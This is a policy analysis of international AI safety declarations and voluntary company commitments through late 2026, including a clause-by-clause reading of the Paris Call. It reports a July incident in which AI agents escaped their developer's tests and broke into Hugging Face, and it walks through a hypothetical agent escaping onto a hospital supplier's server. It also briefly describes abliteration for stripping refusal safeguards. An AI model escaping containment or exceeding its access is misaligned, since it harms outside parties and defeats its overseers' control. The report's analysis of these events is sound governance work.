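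The demand for access goes further than the Seoul pledge, under which companies only had to explain what part outsiders played, if any. In the Call, the leaders recognised that an independent evaluation means little if the evaluator sees only what a customer sees. But somebody has to decide which evaluators are "qualified" and how much access is "sufficient". A company might consider a few weeks with the finished product enough, while an evaluator might want to run the model with its safeguards off and read the records of internal tests. The demand adds little to the Seoul pledge if companies settle such disputes, whereas a government or an international body could require a company to open an unreleased model to people it did not choose.

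Of the leaders' demands, incident reporting fits the events of July most closely. Other developers run similar tests and would want to know quickly how OpenAI's agents got out. But a company that reports candidly risks lawsuits and bad publicity that a silent competitor avoids, so voluntary reporting is likely to miss the incidents that matter most. The leaders also did not specify what counts as a serious incident or how soon a company must report one.

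The proposed institution would continue the work left unfinished in Seoul, where ministers had hoped to develop shared thresholds. If governments set a threshold at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the institution would need an agreed test for that ability, evaluators who could run it on models that companies had not yet released, and a rule requiring developers to hand over the results. States would meet if a model crossed the threshold. The leaders did not specify what the meeting could decide, and it might decide nothing. But companies decide such matters alone under the Seoul commitments, so even a meeting would give governments a say they lack today.

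Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. So the leaders who did sign were mostly making demands of companies outside their jurisdictions. Some of the absent governments had similar aims. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Macron pressed at the UN for stronger controls, and seven weeks later he hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Burnham and Macron may each have preferred to lead their own initiative.

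### A week at the United Nations

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on the day the Call appeared that safeguards were "unravelling", and pointed to the break-in. That week, on 22 September, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI, which was close to the language of the AI workers' letter. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

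The Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September and heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The speakers represented both the company that had lost control of its agents and the company those agents had attacked. All three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests covered much of what the Finnish and Norwegian leaders had demanded two days earlier.

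Unlike an AI summit, the Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But a briefing creates no duties, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Neither had signed the Call, and Trump had just told the General Assembly that he opposed international control. So for now, the Council gives governments and companies a place to argue about AI but does not set rules for it.

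### Did the calls lack practical means?

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He called the week's appeals inspiring, but he objected that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". In Aguirre's view, every country should immediately do four things:

- license AI companies, with a requirement to guarantee that systems are controllable and safe both before development and before release
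- make companies liable for significant harm, and their executives criminally liable
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements

He is right that the Call contains no date, no penalty and no promise to legislate. Its defenders can reply that political agreement usually comes before law, and that diplomats can now start drafting from a text that mentions verification and thresholds. That reply is weaker because the plan for thresholds that ministers made at Seoul came to nothing.

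The absence of the main powers also limits Aguirre's own remedies. Finland has no authority to license a training run in California. It could keep a company out of the Finnish market, but that would barely affect the company and would deprive Finnish hospitals and banks of a tool they may depend on. Twenty countries and the EU would be much harder to ignore if they acted together, and the common standards proposed in the Call could give them a basis for doing so. Even then, halting recursive self-improvement would require the American and Chinese governments to cooperate.

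Holding companies liable requires less diplomacy. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). A court could decide what OpenAI owed to the people its agents might harm, and its ruling would bind the company, unlike the autumn's declarations. But the ruling would come after the harm, and a fine would do little to repair a catastrophe.

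### The White House Accord

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Fifteen days later he brought the heads of the largest American AI companies to the White House and published an agreement with them. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The "super intelligence" in the accord's name is Trump's preferred term for AI.

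Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in prompted the talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is based on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised four layers of protection.

The innermost layer is controls on the models themselves. Companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. They also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. These controls address what went wrong in July more directly than anything the 22 leaders asked of companies, because they apply while a model is still in training.

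An internal team will then check that the controls work as intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the two outer layers as independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

An auditor may confirm that a company has a monitoring system, that staff respond to its alerts and that the board receives reports without testing a model, whereas an evaluator tries to find out what the model can do. A company could therefore pass an honest audit of its procedures even if nobody outside the company has examined its model closely.

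The deadlines that followed suggest that the White House also expects some evaluation. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent compliance review committees. A partnership needs the consent of both sides, so a company will keep a say in who examines its models and how deeply. This falls short of the Call, in which the leaders wanted evaluators to have whatever access they need to assess the risks.

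Trump and the companies described the accord as "morally binding", which puts it in the same category as the Seoul pledges. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force and the companies agreed to treat the new deadlines as binding, but nobody has announced what will happen to a company that misses one.

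The accord has one advantage over the international texts. The government that signed it can regulate the companies in a way that a Finnish prime minister cannot. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, that government was considering turning the framework into binding regulation.

### What the American government would accept

In the weeks after the accord, Trump became more willing to acknowledge that AI is dangerous but barely softened his opposition to regulation. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management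 but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These statements are more consistent than they first appear. Trump accepts precautions that American companies design for themselves under his government's supervision, but he refuses rules from other countries or an international body. That position allows incident reports and outside evaluators within the United States, but it rules out the most ambitious item in the Call, an institution with the power to verify what American developers are doing. The condition about China also recreates the prisoner's dilemma between rival states.

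Congress may take a different course. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and for security standards for autonomous agents. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for immediate legislation and a standalone AI regulator. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and LaCasse expects new debates on AI safety. A federal bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

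### Bridgetown and the poorer countries

Pressure from outside government continued through October. About 400 scientists published an open letter and campaigners launched a public movement called Team Human, though neither imposes obligations on anyone. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human as demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Most of these leaders govern countries without a frontier developer. Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November with such countries in mind.

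Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. No other appeal for international rules that autumn had a deadline. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

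Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, saw this as the summit heeding the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

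Unlike the New Delhi summit, the Bridgetown summit combined safety with the sharing of AI's benefits, which weakens the argument that a summit has to choose between them. The two are also connected in practice, because a country without computing power or trained staff cannot evaluate a model itself, however much access the developer offers, and has to rely on what a foreign government or company tells it.

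### The Dumfries House Principles

In the autumn King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. After two months of negotiation, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms agreed in early December to ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations. Days earlier, Burnham had warned that AI was nearing a "tipping point" and called for global cooperation.

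The two main goals of the principles are to protect the environment and to make sure that AI serves people. Developers committed to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said AI should be a tool for science and human progress and should not become an autonomous entity to which people risk ceding control.

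Most people would agree with these principles, but an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken them. A developer could reasonably claim to value prudence while releasing a model that its critics consider reckless. The Seoul commitments at least oblige a company to publish thresholds, and the White House Accord now includes dates. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are, and the foundation that drafted them has no power to enforce them.

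## What does the Paris Call of November 2026 commit its signatories to?

Signatories of the Paris Call promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models, comply with national safety standards and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. The declaration contains no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and its clause on outside evaluators lets developers largely continue their current practices. Britain wants to advance the work through the G20 in 2027.

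### Who signed?

Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in Paris and online, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc.

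The number of signatories changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news agency report, repeated these figures, and Stanciuc also counted six states and ten companies.

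On 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands published a list of nine states and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the earlier list, and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil society groups without explanation. Because the Dutch list is the later one, its totals are the best count as of that date. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the number may have changed since.

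The Dutch government dates all nine states' signatures to 9 November. But *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), a statement the British Prime Minister's Office issued that afternoon, does not mention a signing. Britain may have signed later that day.

The versions also differ in the list of areas where participants want immediate results. The French and Dutch versions list "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version omits "verification". Canada posted its version about an hour before the Élysée did, so it may reproduce an earlier draft. Verification means checking that others keep their promises. Including it would be a large addition if the text gave a method, but the word appears only in the introduction and no later clause provides one.

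Among the companies that signed, OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes video software, so several of the promises barely concern those two. Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris.

### "Commit", "recognize" and "acknowledge"

A signatory that *commits* to something promises to do it, and others can later point out if it doesn't. A signatory that *recognizes* a need or *acknowledges* a risk only agrees that the need or risk exists. A government or company can hardly break a clause of this second kind, because the clause doesn't require it to act.

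The table sets out the main clauses. None of them has a date.

| What the clause covers | Who acts | Verb | Wording that weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers | "Are committed to establishing" | "Building on existing frameworks" |
| Publishing evaluation findings and creating a shared repository | All signatories | "Agree to publish" | "Non-sensitive"; the repository "could encompass" various things |
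| Complying with safety standards | All signatories | "Commit to ensure" | Only standards "established or recognized" by national authorities |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" | No promise to pass a law |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" | No audience or timing |
| Outside evaluation of models | Developers | "Commit" to "support" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and more |
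| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "Commit to implement" | "Within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "Acknowledge" | No action named |
| Internal monitoring and risk management | Developers | "Recognize the importance" | "Working on" a governance structure |
| Sharing news of serious incidents | All signatories | "Recognize the value" | "Exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |
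| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "Commit to offer" | "Systemic risks"; "reasonable grounds" |

The verbs are only a rough guide to the strength of each commitment, because a strong verb can introduce a weak promise. Developers "are committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, but a company could work on one for years without finishing it. In the clause on internal monitoring, a weak verb introduces a stronger requirement. Developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management. The awkward wording looks like a compromise over whether to include "must".

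It is also unclear who has to carry out some of the commitments. The first and third apply to "policy makers, researchers and developers", without dividing the work among them. Nobody on the Dutch list signed on behalf of researchers.

### A common framework and a public repository

Under the first commitment, signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. At present, two developers may test whether their models could help a novice make a pathogen, one by asking the model multiple-choice questions and the other by watching volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with its help. Nobody can tell from the two results which model is more dangerous, whereas a shared method would make the results comparable.

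The signatories name specific dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. Ministers covered similar dangers at Seoul, but governments left them out at New Delhi. The signatories do not specify how dangerous a model may be before a developer has to stop. The phrase "building on existing frameworks" also leaves open how much will be new, since most frontier developers already have a safety framework. The signatories look to existing networks, including the international network of safety institutes, to help make methods and results comparable.

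They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold protocols for *red-teaming* (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. A university group without the resources to design its own biology evaluation could copy one from the repository and run it on any model it can access.

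Some findings are too sensitive to publish. A detailed account of how a tester got past a model's filters would help attackers, and a developer could train its model on published test questions to inflate its score. But whoever holds a finding apparently decides whether it is sensitive. Results showing a serious danger are the most likely to stay private, so a repository filled this way would make models look safer than they are. Signatories could reduce this bias by recording the subject of each result they withhold, but they have not agreed to do so. They also have not chosen anyone to run the repository or pay for it.

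### What developers owe outside evaluators

The clause on outside evaluators matters most for access, and it has more caveats than any other clause. Developers commit to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

It is hard to decide in advance how much outside evaluation is "proportionate to the risk", because evaluators are there partly to find out how large the risk is. A more dangerous model deserves a closer look, but before the evaluation, the only estimate of the danger comes from the developer's own tests. A developer that has underestimated the danger will conclude that a brief outside check is proportionate.

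The phrase "consistent with existing practices" weakens the commitment more. Suppose a developer normally lets an evaluator send questions to a finished model for two weeks before release. If the evaluator asks for a version without safeguards and the records of internal tests, the developer can refuse and still keep its promise, because its existing practice includes neither. The drafters may have wanted to protect companies' existing agreements with safety institutes, which would be reasonable, but the wording protects poor arrangements as well as good ones.

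"Support" is vague too. It could mean giving evaluators a version of the model with its safeguards off, or just answering their emails. Nobody has the job of deciding who counts as "qualified". The Call for Control, in which leaders had asked for "sufficient access to assess risks", is stronger on this point. The Paris Call does not mention access to models.

Macron described the outcome more generously, writing on X that everyone at the meeting had made commitments on three priorities, the first of which was better independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models. Bessent was at the meeting, but his government signed nothing. The developers who signed promised to support independent assessment only where appropriate, and to publish only what isn't sensitive.

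Another clause could give evaluators more. All signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This commitment has no "where appropriate" qualifier, but it covers only standards that a competent national authority has established or recognised. If a signatory country's authority adopted a standard requiring evaluators to test models with the safeguards off, developers under that authority would have committed to strict compliance. Where no such standard exists, the clause requires nothing. National authorities may also disagree, so the same model could be subject to a demanding standard in one country and none in another.

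The disclosure promise is firmer than the one on evaluation. Developers commit to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", and the qualifications about proportion come only afterwards. The promise is not limited to models on sale. However, the signatories do not specify how much detail to give or to whom, so a company could satisfy it with a few general paragraphs or a confidential letter to one ministry.

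### Shutdown during training and internal use

Developers commit to putting in place fail-safe ways to stop any model operations they control, "including during training and internal use". This clause responds most directly to the events of the preceding summer, when agents escaped from a developer's own tests, which a commitment limited to released models would not have covered.

In engineering, a *fail-safe* device goes into a safe state when something breaks. A lorry's air brakes, for example, come on when air pressure is lost. A fail-safe mechanism for a model would stop it automatically if the monitoring system went offline, whereas an ordinary off switch works only if somebody notices the trouble and presses it. The promise is demanding if read strictly, but its bracketed examples are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company might claim that cutting a model's internet connection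 is enough.

Developers promise to have the mechanism, but not to use it in any particular situation. The clause covers only operations "within their control", which excludes a stolen copy of the weights or one that a user has legitimately downloaded. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that the mechanism works, because that would take a drill on the systems where the company trains and runs its models, and developers have not promised to allow one.

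### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Some users remove its safeguards. The signatories mention *abliteration*, a technique for finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. The edited model keeps most of its abilities but rarely refuses a request.

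Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models for research, innovation and safety, but they do not promise to do anything. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so any effective precaution has to come before release. For example, a developer could hire people to try to remove the safeguards, measure what the altered model can do, and keep the weights private if the result is dangerous enough.

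The wording is probably gentle because of who took part. Mistral AI publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face runs the platform where much of the world shares model weights. They also have a good argument for openness, because researchers who cannot get inside a closed model can study an open one as closely as they like. Requiring a test before release would not have threatened that access for most models, and it would have committed signatories to something concrete.

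### Legal responsibility, alerts and whistleblowers

Governments recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They want to protect the people affected and give AI companies "legal certainty". These aims can conflict, because a law that capped what a developer has to pay would give the developer certainty but leave the victims of a disaster with less.

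Under the third commitment, signatories promise information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They call rapid alert systems "essential", but the details are weaker. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but do not commit to setting one up.

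The promise on whistleblowers is the firmest that governments make on their own. They commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and "other relevant stakeholders" can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Those stakeholders could include an outside evaluator who has seen something alarming while bound by a confidentiality agreement. Such people may be the only ones who can tell a government about a danger that a company has decided not to report.

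A confidential reporting channel is easy to set up, but protection from retaliation usually requires a law, and a government's laws apply only within its borders. An engineer in San Francisco could write to a French ministry, which could do little if their employer found out and fired them. The American government, which could do more, did not sign. The whistleblower also needs "reasonable grounds" and a concern about "systemic risks", which the signatories do not define. Someone who has seen a single worrying test result may not know whether it qualifies.

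### If an agent escapes

Suppose a developer that has signed the Paris Call is using an unreleased agent to look for flaws in the company's own software. Overnight, the agent escapes its test environment and logs in to a hospital supplier's server. An engineer notices the next morning, and the developer wants to do what it promised.

**Shutdown.** The company should already have a mechanism that covers internal use, and it can stop every copy of the agent it runs, but nothing obliges it to do so. It could instead block the agent's internet access and let the work continue, since the clause lists restrictions among its examples. If the agent has copied itself to the supplier's server, that copy may be beyond the developer's control and so outside the promise. The signatories set no conditions for switching the agent back on, and nobody outside the company has to approve the restart.

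The escape looks like an "AI control incident", but the signatories have yet to write the classification that would determine whether it is a serious one. If it is, the developer has recognised the value of sharing "timely" information, which could mean within hours or within months. The declaration mentions sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. The hospital supplier whose server the developer's agent entered is none of these, so the developer has not promised to tell it.

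The Paris Call is less firm than Britain's planned cybersecurity rules because it specifies neither a deadline in hours nor a fine. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a British bill will require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners.

The developer has promised to support independent evaluation of its models, where appropriate. An evaluator could test the agent again to see whether it tries to escape. But an inquiry into the incident would need the logs from that night, the settings of the test environment and interviews with the staff on duty, none of which the developer has promised. If a national authority has set a standard that requires such an inquiry, the developer has to comply. Otherwise, it can decide whether to allow one.

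The Call gives outsiders more grounds to press for publication. The company has committed to disclose known risks, and it now knows that its agent can break out of a test environment. If the agent escaped during an evaluation, the result is also a finding that signatories agreed to publish unless it is sensitive. The company might reasonably withhold details of an unrepaired flaw. Complete silence would be harder to justify, but the company could wait for months because the commitment has no deadline.

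If the managers decide to keep quiet, an employee could use a whistleblower channel, provided a government has set one up. A careful company would stop the agent, phone the supplier, call in investigators and publish an account, but it would do so on its own judgment, much as it would have before signing.

### No shared limits

Stanciuc reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint about enforcement and also noted that the Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk. Such limits, or red lines, would bind every developer regardless of its own policy. CeSIA had been campaigning for them for some time. It argued in its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored.

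CeSIA instead proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends out evaluation and inspection teams. The new agency would set common red lines for AI and check that developers respect them. CeSIA accepts that data centres differ from nuclear plants but argues that some of the methods would carry over. Guterres backed the idea of such an agency as early as 2023. CeSIA is also behind the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, a global call for red lines. It has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

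The escaped agent shows why limits matter. If developers shared a rule that any agent that enters an outside system must stay shut down until an independent team has found the cause, the agent's developer and its rivals would know what to do. A company would not lose ground by following the rule, because its rivals would have to follow it too.

The Paris Call's defenders have a reasonable case for it as a first step. Governments can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure, and a common framework with comparable results would give them the measurements. The milder wording also attracted support that stronger texts lacked. France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call, but none of them had signed the Call for Control when it appeared in September; Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out France's absence. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and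 their home government, which rejects international rules, did not stop them. The clauses on training and internal use cover work inside the companies, where the summer's failures happened.

But the argument from measurement would be more persuasive if the signatories had planned to use the results to set limits. Ministers at Seoul made such a plan in 2024, with a target date, but it lapsed. The Paris signatories did not revive it or schedule another meeting at which anyone could. They also did not mention recursive self-improvement, although in July AI company staff had brought up the speed of automated development. CeSIA is right that the text falls short on limits, and because the signatories planned no next step, any progress from here depends on someone else.

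### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has offered to do so. In 2027 it will chair the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common global principles and standards. He wanted them to secure the "transparency and access" that governments need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report of the speech. He repeated the plan for standards on Macron's call in November.

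On 30 November, Burnham gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
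- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third go a little further than the Paris Call because they include the public among those who should be told about risks and do not limit the experts' checks with "where appropriate". But each is a single sentence in a press release, and negotiators have not yet had a chance to add qualifications. The details should come from the AI Security Institute, which will publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation.

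The Paris Call commits its signatories to strict compliance with whatever standards national authorities establish or recognise. Its largest gap is that it doesn't specify those standards. If British, French, Canadian and Japanese authorities all recognised the same standard for testing frontier models, signatories would have a specific one to follow, even without agreement across the G20.

Agreement in the G20 will be harder. Only four of the nine Paris signatories (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are members in their own right. The United States and China are also members, which makes the forum attractive but agreement difficult, because its leaders work by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements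 and a very tight timetable.

Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, because a British law written first might clash with the common standards. But if the G20 talks drag on, Britain will be leading the effort without a dedicated law requiring the tests it wants everyone else to accept.

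## Have summit promises been kept, and would binding rules work better?

Companies have only partly kept the Seoul commitments. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, and four leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop if a model proves too dangerous. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish frameworks. The laws add penalties, but each company still writes its own rules, and California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Plans to reform the summits or agree on a treaty depend on the United States and China.

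### Who published a framework?

The signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety policies. By March, twelve had published a policy or a draft of one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's draft was made up largely of placeholders and that the company published a fuller version in August, six months late. Her article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

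METR counted again in December 2025 and found the same twelve signatories with frameworks. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either. The six include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but also Mistral, the leading French developer. In July 2026, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework.

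The pledge also required companies to set thresholds and explain what they would do if they reached one. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere had none. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague threshold counted as much as a precise one.

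### How much do the frameworks promise?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%.

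Companies scored lowest where the Seoul pledge was most ambitious. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe" or "acceptable". All twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. They did better on who decides whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is avoidable. The scores also involve judgment, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. More importantly, Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote, so a careful company that publishes little would score lower than a careless one with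 a good drafter.

### Did companies change what they do?

xAI shows how far conduct can depart from a document. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher.

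Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has followed its framework. Google, for example, promises new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its earlier evaluations applied, then that it had run additional ones. It may well have run them, but it had not published them.

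The most detailed study of whether companies kept their promises covers an earlier set, made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched sixteen companies' public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

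Those scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well scores zero if it doesn't describe its security. Several companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and they blamed much of the disagreement on vague pledges, which made it hard to decide, for instance, whether a company had "advanced privacy".

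The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index has a wider scope. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts chose their own weightings, and the institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, keeps their individual grades confidential. The four companies that did not answer the survey also received the four lowest scores, so not responding may have lowered their scores. The index only covers evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

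### Did signing make a difference?

The index includes two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, which allows a rough comparison. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments? | Published a framework? | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
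| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The five signatories that published a framework average 1.78 on the index. The two that signed but published none average 0.61, slightly below the 0.67 of the two that never signed. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and the index gives credit for signing, which slightly favours signatories. Still, outsiders seem to learn almost nothing about a company's safety practices from a signature without a framework.

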